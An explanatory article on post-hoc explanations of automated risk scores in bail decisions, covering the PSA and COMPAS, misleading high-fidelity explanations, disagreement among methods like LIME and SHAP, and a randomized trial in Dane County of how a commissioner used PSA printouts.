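# Post-hoc explanations of automated scores: how judges and other decision-makers respond to them

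## What is a post-hoc explanation of a score, and what is it meant to achieve?

Courts, lenders, hospitals and public agencies use automated systems to help them make decisions about people. These systems use facts about a person or case to assign a score, which is a number or category that informs the decision. The score often leads to a recommendation, such as releasing a defendant without bail. A human official usually makes the final decision and can depart from the recommendation, which is called an override.

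A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a system gave an output, produced after the output and separately from the computation that produced it. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops these accounts, have several aims for them. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, describe the hope that explanations will help decision-makers spot errors, correct for biases, and combine the system's reasoning with their own. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, add legal compliance, public trust, and tracing responsibility back to people. These aims can conflict, since a reader who trusts a system more may check it less.

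### A score that anyone can work out

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring tool that many US courts consult when deciding whether, and on what conditions, to release a defendant before trial. The foundation Arnold Ventures created it in 2013 from 1.5 million case records, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts use the tool. Only about half of the records were usable, because in the others the data were incomplete or the defendant had stayed in jail and so had no chance to miss a hearing or commit an offense on release.

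APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists the nine factors the PSA uses and the three results it produces from them. Two results are scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court (FTA) and one for a new criminal arrest (NCA). Higher numbers mean higher risk. The third is a flag, either present or absent, concerning arrest for a new violent offense.

Take an invented defendant, Daniel, aged 24, whom police have arrested for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanor conviction, and he missed a court hearing last year. The point tables in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him these results:

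| Factor | Daniel | FTA points | NCA points | Violence points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 24 | – | 0 | – |
| Current violent offense (extra point if 20 or younger) | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
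| Failure to appear, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Failure to appear, older | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| **Result** | | Score 4 | Score 4 | No flag |

Each jurisdiction writes its own matrix for turning scores into a recommendation. In New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), a failure-to-appear (FTA) score of 4 with a new-criminal-activity (NCA) score of 4 leads to release at monitoring level 2, which requires one phone call and one face-to-face meeting a month. Level 1 requires only the phone call. The framework also contains rules about charges, and a score of 6 on either scale produces a preliminary recommendation against release.

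Other places may do this differently. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves detention out of the matrix because federal and state law determine who is eligible for it. The guide also notes that a person with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, so many jurisdictions add rules for serious charges. Judges can still depart from the matrix and the added rules.

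### Explaining Daniel's recommendation

Suppose now that Daniel's judge could not see the table and had to rely on an explanation of why the system recommended level 2.

The explanation might be a list of weighted factors. For the NCA score, the list would give a pending charge 60% of the weight, a misdemeanor conviction 20% and a missed hearing 20%. For the FTA score, the missed hearing would get 50% and the other two 25% each, so a judge who saw only one list would misjudge the other score. Some lists don't concern the individual. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a lending experiment in which the weights described the model as a whole and were therefore the same for every applicant.

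A counterfactual explanation states which small change in the inputs would have changed the output. In the standard formal version, given by Yacoby and colleagues, it is the input x′ that minimizes the distance d(x, x′) from the real input x, subject to f(x′) = y′, where f is the system and y′ is the different output. For Daniel it might be, "With no pending charge, the recommendation would have been level 1." That is true, but removing the missed hearing or the conviction would also have led to level 1. His five NCA points are the fewest that earn a score of 4, so losing any one of them is enough. A judge who read only the sentence about the pending charge could easily think that charge was decisive. A change can also raise the recommendation, which would have been level 3 if Daniel had been 22. Yacoby and colleagues, who showed counterfactuals to eight sitting judges, searched for every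 change to a single factor that would have altered the recommendation.

Another option is a simplified rule, such as "if the defendant has a pending charge and missed a hearing in the past two years, recommend level 2." This rule matches the system's recommendation for Daniel, but not for a man of the same age who has the same pending charge and missed hearing but no conviction. The system gives that man an FTA score of 4, an NCA score of 3 and a recommendation of level 1. A rule's fidelity is the share of cases in which it matches the system's output.

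Daniel's judge might instead get a short list of main reasons: a pending charge, a recent failure to appear, and a prior conviction. All three are correct, but without weights the judge cannot tell that the pending charge counts three times as much toward the NCA score as either of the others, or that Daniel's score is at the edge of a band.

The last type of explanation is a written rationale, which a language model can now produce for almost any score: "Daniel has an unresolved case and recently missed court, so regular in-person contact will help him return." Of the five types, this one reads most naturally but is least tied to the calculation. The PSA does not estimate how a monthly meeting affects anyone, and APPR's own guide describes the research on pretrial monitoring as mixed.

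Each of these is a partial explanation, showing only some of what influenced the score. The table of points, by contrast, is the computation itself. Lima and colleagues call a model transparent when a person can simulate it, explain each of its parts and follow it to its result, and the PSA meets that definition. To avoid human error, APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to calculate scores by hand. But it also requires every report to show the person's results on all nine factors, so a judge with the point tables can check the arithmetic.

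This makes the PSA useful for seeing what an explanation leaves out. When a model has thousands of inputs, or a vendor keeps its formula secret, the judge has nothing to compare the explanation with. Even with a readable model, the table does not show why a pending charge is worth three points, whether the court's record of the missed hearing is accurate, or whether Daniel was in hospital that day.

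### Accountability and automation bias

Much of the case for explanations rests on accountability, a word that people use loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Many later writers on algorithms adopted this definition.

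Suppose Daniel appeals against the monthly meetings. The judge is the actor and the appeal court is the forum. The appeal court can ask why one missed hearing justified the condition and strike it out. The court system that adopted the PSA can also be an actor, answerable to a legislature or an auditor.

Bovens argues that transparency alone does not amount to accountability, because open information need not lead to scrutiny by any particular forum. The same is true of an explanation attached to a score. It can give a lawyer something to ask about, but someone still has to ask, and the software that generated the explanation cannot face consequences.

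*Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) compares Bovens's definition of accountability with that of the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, who ties the sanction to a failure to give an account. An agency could easily meet Lindberg's standard by attaching a generated explanation to every score. Under Bovens's definition, the forum also judges the conduct, so the agency can still face a sanction for a bad decision that it explained fluently.

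Lima and colleagues think explanations can do harm. They suggest that people may start to blame a system that seems to have reasons of its own, which takes attention away from its developers. People may also blame the person who was scored, because that person appears to have had control over the result. Daniel, for example, cannot undo his conviction, even if a counterfactual implies that he could. The argument draws on experiments in which people blamed algorithms with or without explanations, so any added effect of explanations is still conjecture.

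A more common worry is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking it, including when the advice is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links it to overlooking problems that a system fails to flag and to acting on the system's incorrect advice. Following a wrong recommendation is called overreliance. Automation bias is one cause of overreliance, but a judge can also check a bad score carefully and still agree with it.

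Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. They doubt that awareness will be enough, because the causes include the overseers' motivation and the organization around them, which providers do not control.

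### Two hypotheses and a way to tell them apart

If explanations support accountability, readers should reject more wrong scores. For example, Daniel's judge sees "pending charge" at the top of the list, remembers that the prosecutor dropped that charge last week, and sets the recommendation aside. But explanations could instead make readers complacent, because a system that gives any reasons at all looks competent. Readers should then follow more scores, whether right or wrong.

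Explanations could plausibly reduce overreliance on AI advice or increase it. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), earlier experiments found no reduction because they used a narrow range of tasks, in which an explanation did little to make checking easier. However, in a pilot study by Jakubik and colleagues, 121 laypeople decided on loan applications with AI advice, and those who also saw the predicted financial outcome of each option tended to follow the advice more often, especially when it was wrong. This finding is preliminary.

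Asking people how much they trust a system will not decide between the two hypotheses. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behavior. It also shows that the rate of agreement is a poor guide, because a person who usually agrees with an accurate system may be judging well or simply going along with it.

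What does separate the hypotheses is a pair of numbers. Call a score right if it leads to the correct recommendation. Let p be the share of scores that are right, a the share of right scores that people follow, and b the share of wrong scores that people follow. In a yes/no decision there are two ways to be correct, following a right score or rejecting a wrong one, so

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b).

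The accountability hypothesis predicts that an explanation lowers b. The complacency hypothesis predicts that it raises both a and b. Accuracy on its own can hide the difference, as an example with 100 cases and p = 0.8 shows:

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of right scores followed (a) | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Share of wrong scores followed (b) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
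| Right scores followed | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong scores rejected | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Explanation A raises accuracy from 0.78 to 0.81 while the share of errors caught falls from 50% to 25%. This can happen because right scores outnumber wrong ones four to one, so a one-point rise in *a* makes up for a fall of up to four points in *b*. Explanation B reaches the same accuracy by helping people catch more errors. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) work out an equivalent form of this relation in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* and warn that two interventions can look equally effective for this reason.

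Someone who cares only about the total number of mistakes could reasonably want explanation A, since the accuracy of 0.81 is also higher than the 0.80 that would come from following every score. But the usual reason for having a person review the scores is to catch the system's errors, and with explanation A that person misses 15 of the 20, up from 10.

Recent experiments have begun to report the two numbers separately, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) argues all evaluations should. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased how often people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. So there was no measurable drop in how often people caught errors, but also no clear sign that explanations helped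 them tell good advice from bad.

The measure has one serious drawback: it requires knowing which scores were wrong. Experimenters know because they pick the cases, but it is much harder to know in court. Daniel's FTA score expresses a likelihood, so his turning up for the next hearing would not prove it wrong. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that defendant would have come back. Laux and Ruschemeier expect anyone trying to prove automation bias in a legal dispute to face the same difficulty. Court records can show how often judges follow recommendations overall, which is p·a + (1 − p)·b, but nobody can work out a and b from that figure alone.

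## How can an explanation match a model's outputs and still hide what matters?

Developers often judge a post-hoc explanation by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it matches the system's output. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, write this as a formula. Let B be the system, E the explanation (treated as a small model in its own right), and p the distribution of cases that the system handles. The expected disagreement between E and B is

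L(E, B) = the average of ℓ(E(x), B(x)) over cases x drawn from p,

where ℓ is 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 if they match. Fidelity is 1 − L(E, B). At a fidelity of 0.95, the explanation and the system differ in one case out of twenty.

The formula compares only the outputs, not the facts the system used, so an explanation can have high fidelity and still rely on entirely different facts. Fidelity also depends on p, so a value measured in one place may not hold in another.

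### An example with race and address

Imagine a county with 1,000 defendants who live in two districts:

| | East district | West district |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 380 | 20 |
| White defendants | 30 | 570 |

The county's scoring system rates every Black defendant as high risk and every white defendant as low risk. Its explanation reads, "The system rates people from the East district as high risk." This is wrong for the 20 Black defendants in the West and the 30 white defendants in the East, so L(E, B) is 50/1,000 and the fidelity is 0.95. A judge who read the explanation would not learn from it that the system rates Black and white defendants differently.

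Only the scores of those 50 people could show that the system uses race and not address. A judge who dismisses the 5% error as noise ignores that evidence. If every Black defendant lived in the East and every white defendant in the West, there would be no such people, and the fidelity would be 1.

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this extreme case is possible, using two numerical features that are always equal. The system outputs 1 when the prohibited feature is zero or more. The explanation applies the same rule to the permitted feature, so its output always matches the system's.

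The explanation matches the system's outputs only as long as race and address stay correlated. Suppose a second county adopts the system, and half of its 400 Black defendants and half of its 600 white defendants live in the East. The explanation is now wrong about 200 Black defendants and 300 white ones, so its fidelity has dropped to 0.50, although neither the system nor the explanation has changed. Even when the outputs match, the law may distinguish between a system that uses race and one that uses addresses.

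An explanation can also wrongly suggest that a model depends on a particular factor. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks this does not follow, because race correlates with age and criminal history. If COMPAS uses age in a nonlinear way, a linear model can wrongly assign part of the effect of age to race.

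### How strong must the correlation be?

Few correlations are perfect, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also work out how imperfect the correlation can be. They divide the facts about a person into those readers want a system to use, those they want it to avoid, and those they don't mind. An explanation or a system is "acceptable" if it includes the wanted facts and leaves out the prohibited ones. They assume that readers trust a system when its explanation is acceptable and its error is at most some limit, ε₊.

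Now take a system that readers would reject if they could see inside it. An acceptable explanation that wins their trust must exist whenever

L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊.

The terms are as follows:

- L(E, B) is the error of the best explanation when it may use any facts at all. It is small if a short summary can capture the system.
- ε_R is the disagreement between the system and the best acceptable system. It is small if the permitted facts carry nearly the same information as the prohibited ones.
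- ε_A is the extra error that comes from insisting on an acceptable explanation of that acceptable system. It should usually be small, because describing a system that ignores race seldom requires mentioning race.
- ε₊ is the largest error that readers will tolerate.

ε_R counts twice because the proof replaces the real system with the acceptable one and later switches back, and each switch can add up to ε_R of disagreement.

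In the first county, the system is a one-line rule, so the best explanation is the rule itself and L(E, B) is 0. If readers don't mind the use of addresses, the district rule is the best acceptable system, which makes ε_R 0.05. The district rule is also its own explanation, so ε_A is 0. The left side is then 0.10, so the theorem guarantees a misleading explanation for readers who tolerate 10% error. The district rule's actual error is 5%, so the condition requires more tolerance than this example needs.

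### What law students trusted

The theory assumes that readers judge a system by the facts its explanation mentions. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this with 47 law students, of whom 16 reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and 31 at least some familiarity. The students first saw 37 facts recorded about defendants whom US state courts had released on bail, and marked which facts a model should use or avoid. They were clearest that it should avoid race and gender, and they most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

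The researchers then built a bail model that used race and gender and ignored the two wanted facts. It correctly predicted outcomes for 83% of the defendants set aside for testing. In the main comparison, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender appear | Jail terms and failures to appear are included | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
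|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The paper's headline figure, that a misleading explanation made people 9.8 times more likely to trust the model, compares the last row with the first. Fidelity barely varied between the three explanations, so it cannot account for the gap between 10% and 88%. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared. All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

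The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. With 41 people in four groups, each percentage rests on about ten answers, and 9.1% is one person out of eleven. If one more person in that group had said yes, the ratio would have been just under five. The participants were students who considered one model and answered a question about deploying it, but did not decide any cases. The study shows that a high-fidelity explanation can lead readers to approve a model that similar readers would reject after seeing the model itself. It did not measure whether the explanation would lead anyone to follow wrong scores more often.

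The other six students could question the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result fits Bovens's view that accountability needs someone who can ask questions.

### One output, many explanations

An explanation can describe the wrong facts. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that there is often no single right description of a complicated model in the first place. Different methods explain the same output differently, and nothing in the model shows which explanation is correct.

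LIME and SHAP are two of the most common methods. LIME makes many small changes to a case, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them. SHAP starts from the average output for a reference group. It then replaces the group's facts with the person's own, one at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the output. Because these changes depend on the order of replacement, SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

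A small example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a defendant has both a pending charge and a recent missed hearing, and 0 otherwise. This defendant has both. One simple method deletes each fact in turn and records the change in output. SHAP starts from the average output for a reference group, adds the facts in each possible order, and averages each fact's contributions. Suppose 90% of the group have a pending charge and 10% have missed a hearing, independently of each other, so the average output is 0.09. Adding the pending charge first raises the output to 0.10, and the missed hearing then adds 0.90. Adding the missed hearing first raises it to 0.90, and the pending charge then adds 0.10. The second row below gives the averages over the two orders, and the third gives the averages with the two percentages swapped.

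| Method | Pending charge | Missed hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one fact at a time | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP, pending charges common in the reference group | 0.055 | 0.855 |
| SHAP, missed hearings common in the reference group | 0.855 | 0.055 |

All three rows are arithmetically correct, and the model and defendant are the same in each. The first row presents the facts as equally important, the second presents the missed hearing as the main reason, and the third presents the pending charge as the main reason.

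Bordt and colleagues demonstrate the same thing on standard datasets:

- Four methods explained one person's result from one income model. SHAP gave the first of the twelve inputs a large weight, while another method gave the most weight to the ninth.
- On a German dataset about credit risk, which records 20 facts per applicant, a common type of model allowed more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.
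- Two models of diabetes data agreed on 94% of their predictions. Even for a patient about whom they agreed, SHAP gave different explanations.
- A breast cancer model with 96% accuracy produced SHAP explanations that were hard to tell apart from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels.

Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that some of these differences arise because the methods measure different things. They think this makes the problem worse, because the person receiving the explanation rarely has a say in what gets measured. They distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, engineers debugging a model want the most useful explanation and can compare several. The setting is adversarial when a bank has refused a loan and the applicant wants to contest the refusal, because their interests are opposed and the bank supplies the explanation.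 An operator in the bank's position can choose whichever plausible explanation makes its system look best.

Bordt and colleagues also consider an outside examiner who wants to check whether a bank's explanations are honest. The examiner needs to be able to submit cases to the system and see the results, but anyone who can do that can test the system directly and ignore the explanations. In the first county, the examiner could submit the same defendant twice, changing only the race, and see the score change.

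### Do the common methods still disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree. They compared six methods, in 15 pairs, on several kinds of model and data. One test used a neural network trained on seven facts about defendants in the COMPAS data. For 10 of the 15 pairs, the two methods' rankings of these facts were negatively correlated for some defendants, so one method tended to rank high the facts that the other ranked low. Some pairs agreed consistently, and on photographs the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90.

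The same researchers interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they often ran into disagreements between explanations. In a further study, the researchers showed people conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know what to do.

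*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a remedy, which is to train models so that the explanation methods agree about them. Agreement that a model was trained to produce is weaker evidence than agreement that arises without such training. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) attributes most disagreement to differences in how the methods measure an effect, and less to differences in their quality. Sarpong and Commey (2026) take a similar view in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works. They conclude that every method makes assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. A checklist would help a statistician working for the defense, but it would be little help to a judge, who would still have to decide which reference group was the fair one.

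The software in *XALIGN* (2026) displays the results of LIME and two versions of SHAP side by side, so users can see when they disagree. The methods sometimes differ on whether a fact raised or lowered a score. When they agree, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one method, but they could all still be wrong about causes.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It tested the effect of grouping numerical inputs into bands, for example by replacing exact ages with age ranges. With three equally wide bands, about 5% of the total weight in SHAP explanations typically moved, which was enough to reorder facts in the middle of the list but not at the top. This source of error would therefore not have affected a reader who looked only at the three main reasons.

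Researchers can also check explanation methods against a known answer when they can read the model's true weights. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) describes such a test on a model of heart disease risk. SHAP's ranking of the factors came fairly close to the true one, with a rank correlation of 0.87 after 500 samples. LIME leveled off at about 0.63 and misidentified roughly half of the ten strongest factors. These rankings cover the model as a whole, so they don't show how often an individual patient would have received a wrong reason.

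An explanation can depend on the choice of model as well as the choice of method. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five models on each of 24 datasets and looked only at cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of the comparisons, SHAP's rankings for two models had a correlation below 0.5. Among COMPAS defendants whom two of the models both rated as high risk, the main reason was prior convictions for one model and age for the other. Both explanations may be accurate, because the two models compute their scores differently. The gap between types of model was much smaller when Thackshanaramana used LIME, so the 35.4% partly reflects the use of SHAP. Even so, the reason a defendant is given could depend on which of two similarly accurate models the court bought.

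Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give a reason to think that better methods will not solve the problem. They start with all the models that a reader thinks might be in use. Seeing one person's score rules out some of them, and seeing the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if it reduces the number of patterns of outputs that the remaining models can produce for other people.

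Günther and colleagues prove that common methods fail to meet even this low standard when the model may be arbitrarily complex. Take decision trees, which sort people through a series of yes/no questions. A tree with no limit on its depth can isolate each person in a tiny group. So for any explanation SHAP gives for Daniel, and any way of treating a finite sample of other defendants, some tree produces both. SHAP becomes informative if the reader knows that the tree has at most, say, five levels. Counterfactuals also fail for complex models unless they are guaranteed to name the smallest possible change, which practical search methods do not ensure.

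These theorems cover everything a model could do in principle, and models trained on real data are probably not as bad as the worst case. But a defendant who knows nothing about a secret model cannot rule out the worst case.

### Using a model that people can read

Because of problems like these, Rudin wants institutions to stop explaining black boxes and use models that people can read directly for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. She calls a model a black box if it is proprietary or too complicated to understand. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarizes her proposal that nobody should use a black box for such a decision without first proving that no readable model has similar accuracy.

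Rudin argues that if an explanation is right 90% of the time, a reader cannot tell whether the present case belongs to the other 10%. She also writes that an explanation can never have perfect fidelity, because it would then be the model itself. That is true if fidelity means performing the same computation. Perfect fidelity is possible under Lakkaraju and Bastani's definition, which compares only outputs, but it doesn't show which facts the model used.

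Rudin also points to errors in the inputs. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information about each defendant. If each item independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A readable model also makes it easier to consider facts the model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current offense, and she suspects that many judges don't know this.

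Rudin rejects as a myth the most common objection to readable models, that they are less accurate, when the data consist of meaningful facts about people or things. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that different algorithms came within 1% of each other. Interpreting the results led to larger gains because it exposed mistakes in the data. For predicting new arrests, she reports that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS.

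The evidence is less favorable to Rudin's claim outside criminal justice. Across Thackshanaramana's 24 datasets, the best type of tree model averaged 82.7% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for logistic regression. Those datasets included text and other data with hundreds of inputs, all the models ran on default settings, and nobody had refined the data in the way Rudin recommends. The difference is still large enough that a hospital, for example, would want to test her claim on its own patients before relying on it.

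Another objection is that people may not use readable models well. Krishna and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly readable models made people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes. If that holds for judges, a published formula would help lawyers and researchers more than it would help the judge.

Making a model readable also doesn't solve the problem of proxies. Suppose the first county scrapped its system and openly adopted the district rule, which would rate 95% of Black defendants and 5% of white defendants as high risk. Everyone could now read the rule and challenge it, which is an improvement, but they would need figures on the racial makeup of each district to see why they should.

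There are also economic and regulatory objections. One is that secrecy gives companies a reason to invest in new tools. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) reply that academics already build equally accurate models for criminal justice at no cost to the courts. Bordt and colleagues worry that a ban on black boxes could hold back innovation, and they know of no research on how readable models fare when the parties have opposing interests. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess's formal model of regulation suggests that restricting lenders to simple models can be inefficient.

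### Simple formulas that nobody outside can see

The argument about accuracy matters less for courts than it may seem, because most of their tools are already simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on risk assessment and find that most tools now in use are classical statistical formulas. The PSA's points appear to come from logistic regression, rounded to whole numbers, and attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that it is roughly linear. The only advanced machine-learning tool they could find in use was at Pennsylvania's parole board. They say the evidence is mixed on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods, possibly because the tools use only a few facts about each person and there are few complicated patterns to find.

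The PSA and COMPAS therefore differ more in what outsiders can check than in mathematical form. Anyone with the PSA's point tables can recalculate Daniel's scores. COMPAS's owner keeps its weights secret, and even with the formula, checking a score would be tedious because COMPAS draws on 137 questionnaire items. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) lists the consequences of secret tools, including possible due process violations and difficulty confirming that a score came from correct inputs.

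Rudin and colleagues show how much work it takes to check even one statement about a secret formula. According to its documentation, the COMPAS score changes with age in a straight line. If so, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line, because they belong to people with no earlier arrests and nothing else that raises the score. In data from Broward County, Florida, these scores fall more slowly with age after about 33, and more slowly still after about 50. ProPublica's conclusion about race had relied on the assumption that the score changes with age in a straight line.

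Rudin and colleagues also found people with long criminal records and low scores, and could not tell whether these were data errors, calculation errors or correct results. They stress that they cannot confirm their reconstruction, because only Equivant, which sells COMPAS, knows the formula. Equivant could settle the question about age by publishing the weights, but not by attaching a post-hoc explanation to each score.

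## How far do judges and caseworkers follow the scores they are given?

An explanation can only change how people use a score if they use the score at all. It can't reduce overreliance in a judge who ignores every score or already rejects the wrong ones. Researchers have studied what officials do with scores mainly in American courts, and how far officials follow the scores depends heavily on how "following" is defined.

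### A randomized trial in Dane County

The most rigorous evidence comes from an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first real-world randomized trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. Soon after an arrest, a judicial officer called a commissioner holds a short hearing and chooses between a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before release.

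From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but the commissioner received a printout of the results only when the case number was even. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history and age behind them. The trial therefore tested the effect of scores shown with their inputs rather than scores alone.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 cases from the trial's first year. Because staff had calculated the PSA even when nobody in the courtroom saw it, the researchers could count how often the commissioner agreed with it in both groups:

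| PSA recommendation | Commissioner agreed, no printout | Commissioner agreed, with printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 659 of 943 (70%) | 716 of 948 (76%) |

In the trial's own counts, the commissioner agreed with the PSA's recommendation 70% of the time when he had not seen it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi instead report 70% as how often judges who saw the PSA followed it. Seeing the printout raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Most of the agreement was unrelated to the printout and probably arose because the PSA and the commissioner both use criminal records.

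The printout's effect is more informative when measured only in cases where the commissioner would otherwise have departed from its recommendation, which he did 30% of the time without the printout. If seeing the printout never led him to decide against its recommendation, it changed his decision in about one in five of those cases (5.6 ÷ 30). Given the standard error, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 6% to 32%.

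The commissioner issued 705 signature bonds in each group. The printout moved the commissioner toward cash bail in some cases and toward signature bonds in a similar number, so the totals barely changed. Imai and colleagues therefore reported little overall effect on decisions, even though the printout affected individual cases.

In the summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report the same modest movement toward the recommendations across the whole trial. Among defendants with an NCA score of 5, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% when he did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

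### Did the decisions get better?

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. One is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a new offense. The other is cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly.

Randomization gets around this problem. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If fewer of those people have signature bonds in one group, the missing ones must have received cash bail by mistake. So

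change in error rate = change in the share (signature bond, trouble) − change in the share (signature bond, no trouble),

and the court's records contain both terms on the right.

In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, 221 of 948 defendants in cases with the printout got a signature bond and missed a hearing, compared with 218 of 943 without it, a rise of 0.2 percentage points. Another 484 with the printout got a signature bond and appeared, compared with 487 without it, a fall of 0.6 points. The error rate for missed hearings therefore rose by 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between defendants and found no significant change in the error rate for missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes.

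That null result is weaker than it looks. A printout that changes about 5.6% of decisions cannot lower the error rate by much more than 5.6 points, even if every change corrects a mistake. The margin of error for missed hearings, based on the unadjusted counts, is about seven points in either direction. Statistical adjustment probably narrows it, but a real improvement or deterioration could easily have gone undetected in the first year of data.

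With the full data, Danser and colleagues also found no effect on later outcomes. Among defendants whose commissioner had the printout, 28% had a new offense on record before their case ended, compared with 27% of the others. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

They offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, where people with quite different FTA scores missed court at similar rates. The other is that bail hardly deters anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under a lighter bond but not under a stricter one. If so, even a perfect score that the commissioner always followed could have changed outcomes for only about one defendant in twenty.

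### One commissioner, 1,891 cases

The trial had many cases, but Commissioner Jason Hanson conducted the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings, as Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) note in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, an interim report on the trial. The standard error of 2.0 points therefore describes uncertainty about how Hanson responds to the PSA, but it does not measure how much other judges might differ from him, which more hearings in his courtroom could not show either.

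Hanson told the researchers that he started with the FTA score on the printout and the missed hearings behind it, checked for a pending case, and then looked at the NCA score. He gave less weight to the recommendation because he suspected it came from a debate about community standards rather than from evidence. He mostly disregarded the violence flag.

Judge Nicholas McNamara, who sometimes reviewed bail later in a case, also gave the flag little attention, in his case because he didn't know how staff calculated it. Few of his colleagues consulted the printouts.

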